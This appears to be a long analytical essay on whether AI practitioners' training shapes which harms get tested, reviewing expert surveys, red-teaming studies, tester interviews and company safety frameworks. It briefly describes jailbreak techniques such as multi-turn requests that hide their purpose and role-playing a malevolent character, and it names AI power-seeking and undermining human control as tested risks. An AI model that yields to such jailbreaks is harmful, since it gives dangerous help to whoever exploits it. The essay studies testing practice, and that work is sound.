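If everyone had chosen three risks at random, 12.5% of the panel would have picked each one. Even the most commonly chosen risk was picked only about twice that often. Nearly three quarters of the panel left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

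The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th when they estimated how severe each harm would be. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing things the severity scale didn't capture. The scale's highest level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, and they acknowledge that such thresholds are easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change. A company that used a similar scale to rank its tests would probably put bioweapons well ahead of emotional dependence on a chatbot, whatever its engineers had studied.

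The severity estimates also came only from people who claimed expertise in the risk concerned. There were 34 such people for environmental harm and 100 for unfair discrimination. People who have spent years studying a risk are likely to consider it serious, either because they know more about it or because that is why they chose to study it. The top-three question avoids this problem because everyone could choose from the full list.

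Saeri and colleagues describe the panel by region, employer, gender and area of risk expertise, but not by the subjects its members had studied, so it is unclear whether the computer scientists chose different risks from the lawyers and social scientists. Only nine members said they worked for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, so the results provide little evidence about the people who test those models.

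Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why experts differ so much over catastrophic harm from AI. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, who made up about 10% of those he had emailed. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with statements about catastrophic risk.

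Many respondents barely knew AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), explaining only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

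Field suggests that some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement. If so, what people learn influences which harms they take seriously, and a standard machine-learning education omits relevant material. But people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field took part in. In a sample of this size, a small group who both know the ideas and share the concern can account for much of a correlation.

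In an experiment within his survey, he randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and he found no clear difference between the passages. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes' reading is much less than a course, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of education. But it makes it less likely that researchers would change their minds as soon as someone explained the arguments to them.

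In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 3.4% of respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk. These results are compatible because a person can think a risk deserves attention without considering it their greatest worry. Field also cites a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The number of researchers who appear to care about a harm depends heavily on whether respondents are asked for their main worry, a probability or simply agreement.

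### Occupation, gender, politics and employers

Differences within the AI field help to show what occupation can and can't explain. The main ones are these:

| Groups compared | Answer | First group | Second group | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Bias is the main worry | 8% | 4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Women and men | More excited than concerned about AI | 30% | 53% | Pew Research Center |
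| Company researchers and others | Hype is the main worry | 7% | 4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Company researchers and others | Jobs are the main worry | 9% | 7% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Company and university researchers | The environment is the main worry | 0% | 2% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Company and university experts | Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | Pew Research Center |

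Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, women were far more worried than men about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information. Among the general public, most differences between men and women on such questions were small. This suggests that gender alone doesn't explain the gap among experts.

Something about the women who work in AI must therefore also matter. They may be more likely to work on ethics, or they may have seen colleagues overlook problems that affect women. Only 27% of the women experts thought that the designers of AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. Because the field is about three-quarters male, its averages mostly reflect men's answers. Jakesch and colleagues estimated that the shortage of women and black people in their practitioner sample explained only about 15% of the gap between practitioners' ratings and the higher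 ratings they were compared with.

Politics particularly affected judgements of fairness. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and the researchers estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups judged fairness. When they controlled for politics, gender and other characteristics, they found no clear difference between practitioners and the public in choosing between fairness and performance, though liberals still favoured fairness.

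This makes it risky to conclude that working in AI makes practitioners care about fairness. It also means the result may not hold for other AI practitioners, because those who don't answer recruitment calls on Twitter may be less liberal than those who do. In that case, a typical test team might care less about fairness than these 140 people did.

The effect of employers is harder to judge. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and practically none of them named the environment as their main worry. The sectors didn't differ significantly on whether regulators should consider AI's effects on different groups. The team compared two groups at a time without adjusting for anything else, so differences in gender, nationality or research topic could explain the gaps between sectors.

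The larger gap Pew found, over confidence in companies, could arise because employees know more about their companies' precautions, because they are loyal, or because sceptics prefer to work elsewhere. But one company employee told Pew's interviewers that companies didn't give responsibility enough weight when deciding what to build and how quickly to release it.

Researchers' main worries differed at least as much by their beliefs about AI's future as by gender or employer. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Among those who thought so, 5% worried most about existential risk or AI escaping human control, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Two computer scientists with identical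 training could disagree about whether this kind of AI is inevitable and so want different tests.

None of the surveys reports results by degree subject. The closest substitute comes from Jakesch and colleagues, who asked respondents in all three groups how familiar they were with machine learning and with user-experience research, the study of how people use a product. Familiarity with machine learning made no clear difference to respondents' ratings or their choices between conflicting values. Those familiar with user-experience research rated privacy, performance, fairness and transparency higher.

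Technical knowledge didn't go with less concern here, although the critics' claim implies that it should. But the result for user research is interesting because understanding how people use machines was also the concern that fell furthest among Cech's engineering students. Technical training may do harm, if it does any, by leaving less room for contact with users rather than by teaching indifference. Or people who care about users may choose to go into user research, which would again be a selection effect.

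### Priorities and tests

None of these respondents was deciding which harms to test for when they answered. Jakesch and colleagues asked what hypothetical product teams should do, and the other surveys mostly asked about AI in general. Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, and two thirds of Pew's, worked at universities or research organisations, so probably few of them decide what a company checks before it releases a model. O'Donovan and colleagues call for research into how researchers' priorities affect the systems companies eventually build, and acknowledge that investors or national security may matter more.

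The surveys suggest that if AI companies rarely test for discrimination, it is unlikely to be because their workers think discrimination doesn't matter. Likelier causes would be cost, employers' incentives, the format of red teaming, or professional culture, which Cech argues can keep engineers' private concerns out of their work. How often companies test for discrimination has to be counted from their papers and release reports.

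The surveys also can't show where people's priorities came from, because none of them compares the same people before and after their training. Saeri and colleagues' panel answered three times, but all within three months, and Field's participants gave their opinions twice in one sitting. A more useful survey for the second step of the claim would ask practitioners to divide a fixed number of testing hours among a list of harms. Researchers could then compare the answers with the tests the same practitioners went on to run.

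## Who tests AI systems, and how they decide what to look for

The third step of the claim is that priorities turn into tests. Checking it requires knowing who does the testing and who told them what to look for. Companies have described some of the outsiders they recruited to test their systems, and two research teams have interviewed testers.

### Who the testers are

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed description of a red team. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the US, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them to make its AI behave badly. Of the 115 who answered questions about themselves, 60 were women, 94 were white and 74 had a college degree, a rate about twice the national one. Only one was Hispanic, and none was under 25. The published results give their level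 of education but not what they studied. Because the survey was anonymous, the team couldn't check whether graduates attacked the model differently from non-graduates, or women from men. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the figures for the whole group may poorly describe the people who did most of the testing.

Anthropic gave the workers a short list of example topics and otherwise let them choose. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, discrimination and hate speech were among the five most common topics. Critics expect engineers to miss harms of this kind, but the result is weak evidence that ordinary people look for harms that engineers miss. The workers earned money for each set of five conversations, and some saved time by asking for an insulting word for one group after another, which probably inflated the count.

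The crowd also missed some kinds of attack, including technical ones. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse the model's ability to write code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful attacks missing from the crowd's data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character.

For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited specialists instead. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in August 2022 it began approaching outside researchers and professionals in 13 areas, including fairness, law, education, healthcare, chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risks. The testers' expertise extended beyond engineering, but OpenAI acknowledged that they tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought its recruitment method probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

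The team included fairness specialists, but its work on bias concentrated on harms of representation, such as stereotypes, rather than harms of allocation, such as biased decisions about who gets a loan. OpenAI's rules banned the use of GPT-4 for high-risk government decisions, including those in policing and immigration, which may have made harms of allocation seem less urgent.

The 2023 exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, was much larger. The White House article *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* puts attendance at 2,244 and lists models from eight developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Visitors to a hacking conference presumably know more about computers than most people, but they couldn't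 freely choose what to test. They took part in a quiz-style contest about false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

The next year's event at the same conference had a different task. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes it as "less flashy and more procedural", with participants all using the same software to report flaws in a single model. If the participants were similar in both years, the organisers influenced the results more than the participants did.

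Testers can evidently use red teaming to look for stereotypes when an organiser asks them to, although the practice may have inherited a preoccupation with enemies from the military. In late 2024, a Singaporean government agency worked with Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event, on a challenge in Asia about stereotypes. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models in English and regional languages.

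| Exercise | Testers | Who chose the harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 US crowdworkers | Mostly the testers |
| GPT-4, from 2022 | Specialists in 13 areas | OpenAI, which adjusted its choices as testing went on |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 conference visitors | The organisers |
| Singapore, 2024 | More than 350 people in nine countries | The organisers |

Testers mostly chose what to look for in only one of the four. In *STAR* (2024), an experiment with 225 testers, software generated each person's instructions, which left them even less choice.

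All of these people were outsiders, and there is hardly any data on employees who test their own company's models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, state as fact that most employee red teamers have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law and ethics. Their only source for this is Gillespie and colleagues, who argued by analogy. The claim may well be true, but neither paper has data on how many red teamers it applies to.

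### How OpenAI chooses outside testers

OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023) invited applications to join a standing group of outside testers and gave the criteria for choosing them. It listed 26 fields of interest. Computer science was one, and the others included anthropology, sociology, law, chemistry and steganography (the hiding of secret messages). OpenAI wanted people with expertise in a relevant field, enthusiasm for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for members of underrepresented groups, people from a range of countries and speakers of more than one language. The last item on the list of criteria was technical ability, which was marked "not required".

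The criteria for applicants are close to what the critics want, but they don't show whom OpenAI accepted. The members had much less influence than employees. OpenAI decided whom to call on for each project, and said some members might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. They worked under non-disclosure agreements, so a sociologist whose suggestion OpenAI had turned down might not have been free to tell anyone.

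OpenAI's internal teams also generally choose the first areas to test before outside testers arrive. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that they do so because they know the model and have seen its early results. The outsiders then refine or broaden the list. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that the internal priorities guide the choice of testers. The company is therefore unlikely to recruit a specialist in a harm that nobody there has thought of.

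Testers can still find problems the company didn't expect. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. But after each round of testing, employees decide whether a finding breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI also turns testers' prompts into automated tests, which it can reuse on later models. A harm that everyone missed in the first round could therefore stay out of the tests for years.

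OpenAI's testing priorities changed from product to product. For GPT-4, they included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model would act on its own to gain power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they included misinformation and biased pictures. OpenAI published its reports on both systems in 2023, and its engineers' values are unlikely to have changed much between them, so the product explains the difference better than the staff's training does. Professional culture could still influence which risks people associate with each product, since a chatbot can stereotype people just as a picture can. For o1, a model built for complex reasoning, OpenAI's summary of the outside testing lists jailbreaks, attack planning, the natural sciences and AI research, but not bias.

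A short summary may leave things out, though, and Ahmad and colleagues' list of example test areas does include bias in hiring, lending and access to education. The testing of GPT-4 had mostly omitted these harms of allocation. Ahmad and colleagues don't explain the addition, which could reflect outside criticism, new uses of the models or a change of mind among the staff.

Ahmad and colleagues let developers decide whether to publish their testers' backgrounds. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on that model's risks and testing, names outside testers. A researcher could look up what these people had studied and see whether the chemists and the sociologists reported different problems. The internal teams that set the first priorities would be harder to study this way, and their training matters more to the claim. These documents date from 2022 to 2024, and OpenAI may recruit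 differently now.

### Researchers who build test datasets

Developers often borrow prompts from public datasets, so the people who compile those datasets also help decide what gets tested. To find out how they work, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched websites where researchers share data and code, listed 107 suitable people and invited 76 of them to an interview. Of the 22 who agreed, 12 had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. The interviewees lived in eight countries. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

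Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search problem, in which the tester looks through endless possible prompts for the ones that break the model. They judged their work by the share of attacks that succeeded, how much ground the attacks covered, and how varied they were. The other two saw it as a detection problem. They started with a definition of bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and measured how accurately they could identify it.

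Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this difference to disciplinary background. They link the search approach to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and the detection approach to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Their list of participants is weak evidence for this. Only two of the 22 gave reinforcement learning as their expertise. Five mentioned NLP, and three of those still saw red teaming as a search. The other two were the only participants who preferred detection, but one of them was studying how users had gotten a chatbot to produce hate speech, so the choice of approach may have come from the project.

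A bigger problem is that all 22 interviewees had a background in computer science. If nurses or sociologists who built such datasets also treated the job as a search, computer science training would not be the reason. The interviews can show how different kinds of computer scientists think about red teaming, but the critics' claim is about how computer scientists differ from everyone else.

Participants mostly decided which harms to look for when they picked their data, not through either approach. One mainly used prompts asking for illegal advice, which he called "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less serious. "Most important" is a judgement about harm, but "most straightforward" may only mean that illegal advice is easier to recognise.

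A harm can go untested because it is hard to judge, as happened with copyright. Two participants couldn't say whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had broken the law. One of them removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, the dataset with a standard list of harms, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. His decision was reasonable, since a test with wrong labels is of little use. But anyone who scores a search by its successes has a reason to avoid harms for which success is debatable, including many social harms.

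Nationality affected some of these choices too. A researcher in Israel who was building a dataset about stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US. Another participant, who was working abroad, found it hard to say whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful because the law was different in his home country. A third reported that when asked whether phones damage eyesight, a model gave a harsh, sarcastic answer in English and a reassuring one in Chinese. Someone who spoke only English would have missed this difference, regardless of their academic training.

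Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single prompts rather than conversations. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when somebody asks directly, but give instructions after several turns in which the user hides the purpose. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, can't appear in a single exchange. Technical training might encourage people to break a conversation into separate inputs and outputs, but single prompts are also much cheaper to test and check. Participants complained about the cost of running models and the difficulty of finding human evaluators, and one had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats.

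The clearest sign of professional culture comes from a researcher with a machine-learning background, who disliked projects that just rewrite prompts because such work "does not contribute much in terms of technology". He was judging the work by its technical novelty rather than by the harms it might reveal, which resembles the ranking of technical above social skill that Cech describes. Yet he also thought red teaming would benefit from working with scholars in the humanities and social sciences, whom he considered more sensitive to some ideas than computer scientists are.

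None of the 22 had worked with anyone from outside computer science on red teaming, although a few had done so on other projects. Cech's theory predicts this kind of gap between what people privately think and what they do at work. But a young researcher who needs to publish may simply give reviewers the new techniques they reward. One participant chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, so he could compare his results with theirs fairly. Reviewers' preferences seem to me only partly a product of the professional culture. These reviewers are computer scientists too, but reviewers in any subject want results they can compare.

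### Bosses, clients and deadlines

*Organization Matters*, a study of how organisations affect red teaming, draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did such work or were closely involved in it. The first two interviews were pilots, leaving 15 in the formal study, which is probably why some of the paper's counts add up to 15. Most participants were in their twenties, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Five were university researchers, and most of the others worked for technology companies.

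Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said testing started after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes. On the fifth day of one project, a tester's boss hinted that his team should lose on purpose to the "blue team", the colleagues defending the system.

In another project, outside testers got into an AI weather-forecasting system through a back door and paused its sensors. They also made it produce reports of invented disasters, which managers at first considered using to promote the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. Engineers supposedly take security holes like this one seriously, so indifference to social questions can't explain why the managers objected.

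Some testers worked from lists. At a social media company, four people each had a share of a list of banned keywords and checked whether a model that commented on users' posts would use them. Their discussions didn't go beyond the list. A crisis management specialist, brought in by a government project as an outside expert, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat the terms.

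He is the closest either interview study comes to a comparison with another discipline. His expertise was in crises rather than software, but he tested for what was on his list, much as the social media employees did. His example shows that a tester's training can matter little once someone else has defined the harm, though it is only one case, and testers outside China may have more freedom.

Competition also set limits. An employee of an online shopping company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant company in its industry because regulators were unlikely to single it out. She also thought that firms trying to catch up with the market leaders were less able to spend money and computing power on security.

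Testers often had too little status to object. On one government project, a red team of six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team had only four part-time interns. Managers at one company gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

*Organization Matters* also cites research on software workers by Widder and colleagues, who found that companies often treat AI ethics as a low-status chore and leave it to women and other underrepresented staff. Under time pressure, people narrowed their ethical criticisms to problems that seemed fixable, and some didn't feel entitled to criticise at all. Such an engineer might object to an offensive word in a chatbot's answers but not to the decision to sell the chatbot to children. To an outsider this would look like depoliticisation, although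 the cause might be pressure to meet a release date or fear of the boss.

Bringing in other disciplines didn't always solve the problem. One company consulted psychologists about a therapy chatbot. They understood therapy but not how people behave with a chatbot, and their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed users when the chatbot delivered them, so the team had to shorten them. Few testers had much contact with users either. One company recruited unusually aggressive users to attack its system. But when the researchers asked participants whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. One tester, however, had learned from a user survey that older people who received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again.

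### Training or circumstances

Most of the obstacles in *Organization Matters* come from employers, clients and regulators, and they would hinder a lawyer or sociologist too. This is evidence against professional culture as the main reason companies leave harms out of their tests, but it is weaker than it looks, because people notice when a boss stops a test but not when a test never occurs to them. If Cech is right that engineers learn to see some questions as outside their job, they wouldn't think to mention this in an interview.

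Each team also found the kind of explanation it was looking for. *Organization Matters* set out to study organisations and found organisational obstacles. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who all trained in human-computer interaction, concluded that testers neglect users and the situations in which people use AI.

Commercial pressure does not seem to be the only reason testing is narrow. University researchers usually have no client to please and no product to release, and in *Organization Matters* they do seem more systematic and more willing to talk to regulators. But most participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study were also academics, and they still relied on single prompts and borrowed lists of harms, and rarely asked how risks might differ for children or older people.

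Commercial pressure therefore can't explain everything. Professional culture might explain the rest, but so might academic pressures such as small budgets and the need to publish something new. To separate these two explanations, someone would have to interview researchers from other disciplines who build similar datasets under similar pressures.

Neither study suggests that technical people simply ignore social harms. Two of the testers in *Organization Matters* specialised in racial and religious bias, and participants in the other study had worked on hate speech and stigma. They were more often limited because a manager, a government agency or the creator of an old dataset had already chosen which harms to test for.

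If engineers' professional culture shapes testing, its influence is probably strongest among the people who choose what to test for. *Organization Matters* includes one product manager, who worked on AI for schools. His team didn't consider misleading answers "harmful" in the usual sense, but tested for them anyway because the users were children.

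## Which harms get evaluated, counted from papers and release reports

Interviews reach a few dozen testers at most, so several research teams have counted the harms that appear in hundreds of papers, benchmarks and release reports. These counts are evidence about the third step of the claim, from priorities to tests, because they can be compared with the harms researchers say they worry about. They are much less useful for explaining why a harm is missing.

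### Earlier counts

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what machine-learning researchers praised before chatbots became popular, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences, and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. They began with a list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them.

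Of the 59 values found in the 100 papers, the most common were performance (in 96% of papers), generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. About two thirds didn't connect the work to any need in society, and 98 didn't mention that it could do harm. Those 98 included papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

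This looks a lot like the culture Cech describes, in which technical achievement counts and public welfare is treated as someone else's concern. But the researchers were writing short papers for reviewers, and may have had worries they saw no reason to include. There is also no comparison with another discipline, and highly cited chemistry papers might mention harm just as rarely. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to more of computer science but leaves other disciplines for future work.

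The share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, so some of the values may have come from employers. Few of the papers were about testing for harm.

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 and sorted them into six areas of risk. Of these, 95 concerned stereotypes, unfair representation and toxic language, which is more testing for social harms than the critics' claim would lead us to expect. Coverage was poor for malicious use, harms to people's autonomy, and harms to society, the economy or the environment.

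But many of the tests for social harms were narrow. Of those 95 evaluations, 23% measured whether a model linked men and women with particular jobs. Rauh and colleagues trace this focus partly to Winogender and WinoBias, two datasets from 2018. Researchers built them to study how well software identifies whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" can be the doctor in a sentence. Developers later reused them as general tests of bias, and the same idea spread to image generators. Religion, disability, age and social class got much less attention.

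Most of the evaluations also examined a model's output in isolation. Few studied how people behave when they use the system, and even fewer studied its effects on society. Most evaluated text, while only four evaluated audio output and none evaluated video. Rauh and colleagues describe themselves as research scientists and engineers, so people in technical jobs can evidently notice these gaps.

### What developers report when they release a model

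*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent count. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders. Sixteen volunteers with AI research backgrounds scored the sources on seven subjects. A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developers got it. When two volunteers scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

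| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

The right-hand column counts a paper once for each model it evaluated. Outsiders covered bias much more often and in more detail than developers did. On average, developers' reports scored 0.77 and outside evaluations scored 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers because the team scored every release report on all seven subjects, including those the report left out, but found the outside papers by searching for each subject. A paper found by searching for "stereotype" is unlikely to score 0 on stereotypes.

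Changes within companies are more informative. Meta reported its bias tests thoroughly for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reports by Google and Anthropic show similar declines. Reporting of energy use and emissions fell sharply across the field after the third quarter of 2023. Staff training is a poor explanation for such quick changes. The average score for bias did recover in the last quarter covered, from 0.32 to 1.09, but that average is based on only 11 models.

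Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten developers about what had changed. One said companies played down bias because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies preferred to report nothing. Nobody in the published extracts said that engineers don't think of these harms, but interviews are poor evidence of whether they do, just as they were in *Organization Matters*.

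Companies that hire from the same university courses also differ widely in what they report. Google's reports averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, OpenAI's 0.74, Anthropic's 0.51 and Mistral's 0.32, while xAI's three models scored zero on all seven. Academic developers reported more than companies on energy and emissions but less on bias, though the academic figures cover only eight models. These differences fit the view that employers decide what gets reported. One of the developers said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us".

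### Company papers and unpublished tests

Research papers give a different view of companies' priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

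Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched any of these words. These are percentages of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they make the neglect look worse than it is. The keyword list also has gaps. For harmful influence on users, for example, it included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" but not "manipulation" or "companionship".

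The small gap between 4% and 6% matters more for the critics' claim. If commercial pressure were the whole explanation, universities should have done far better. Shared training could explain why they didn't, but so could a lack of data, because academics can't see how customers use a company's chatbot. The companies did more than the universities on one subject. About 1.6% of their papers dealt with made-up facts, coding errors and other inaccuracies, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Customers complain about such faults, so one would expect companies to study them. Universities were about three times as likely as companies to study misinformation.

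Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, a common kind of release report, so their count covers what companies research and can miss harms they test for without writing a paper. Reuel and colleagues did read release reports, but those reports also omit tests that companies keep private. A company has good reason not to disclose a bias test its model failed, and it may withhold a weapons test because the details would help an attacker. The fall in reporting on bias could mean that companies stopped testing for it, or that they test as much as before and publish less.

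Even when a test really is missing, a count doesn't show why. The staff may not have thought of it, for example, or they may have proposed it and lost the argument, or decided that another company's benchmark was good enough.

### The harms in company safety frameworks

The largest developers also publish rules for their most serious tests. In general, a company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold, tests whether a new model is near it, and strengthens its safeguards if so. At the end of 2025, the main categories were:

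- **Anthropic:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research.
- **OpenAI:** biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
- **Google DeepMind:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adding sections on published risk reports and their review by outsiders. The policy had reached version 3.3 by May. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) still described the policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

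Bias, privacy, job losses and the environment have no category of their own in the 2025 lists. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, AI researchers named misinformation, jobs and bias as their main worry more often than existential risk, which about 3% chose. The most common answer was malicious use, which the frameworks cover in its most extreme forms. The frameworks fit the views of the risk specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study somewhat better. Those specialists ranked weapons and cyberattacks first, but their second choice, concentration of power, is also missing from the frameworks.

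Company policy seems to matter more than the average AI researcher's values in deciding what companies must test for. Those values would probably produce different lists. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on the same harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April, preferring to handle it through other policies, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September. Their engineers' degrees seem unlikely to explain this difference.

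Company policies may also reflect the unusual values of the people who write them. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives together with an "ideology" of existential risk, which they trace to philosophers and researchers who worried about low-probability catastrophes. They don't test this interpretation. If they are right, a culture shapes the tests, but it isn't one that engineering students normally learn. Most of the researchers in Field's survey barely knew instrumental convergence, one of that culture's central ideas.

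A good defence of the frameworks is that a harm's severity should decide whether a company has to test for it, however few people worry about it. A developer can correct a biased chatbot after release, though it will already have treated some people unfairly, but nobody can recall a pathogen. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly reserves its tracked categories for harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that would be sudden or irreversible.

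I find this convincing as a reason to test for weapons, but it doesn't justify leaving out other harms. A slightly unfair hiring model used by thousands of employers could do a lot of damage without a single dramatic event. Engineers in other industries usually weigh severity and likelihood together. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

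Their example shows why both quantities matter. For each type of harmful request, they multiplied how often Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse by how often such requests appear in a collection of real chats. The model refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content. By their formula, it would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a request for sexual content about once in 110. (Their published figure for sexual content is lower, but doesn't match the formula.) Few people would consider sexual content 800 times as important to test for, even though the model would comply with those requests about 800 times as often.

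The frameworks may also shape testing for years. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Where these laws require a company to manage catastrophic risks, it must do so regardless of what its engineers studied.

### Ease of measurement

Some harms may go untested because they are hard to measure. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets more attention than other social harms because people know how to measure it, while the others are "fairly nebulous". For example, there is no automatic classifier for whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier, as there is for toxicity.

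The 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed fit this explanation. Most of them, 170, tested only for risks that researchers already understood, using fixed triggers such as a list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of a familiar risk, and only two looked for problems nobody had foreseen. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Yu and colleagues describe the usual prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement".

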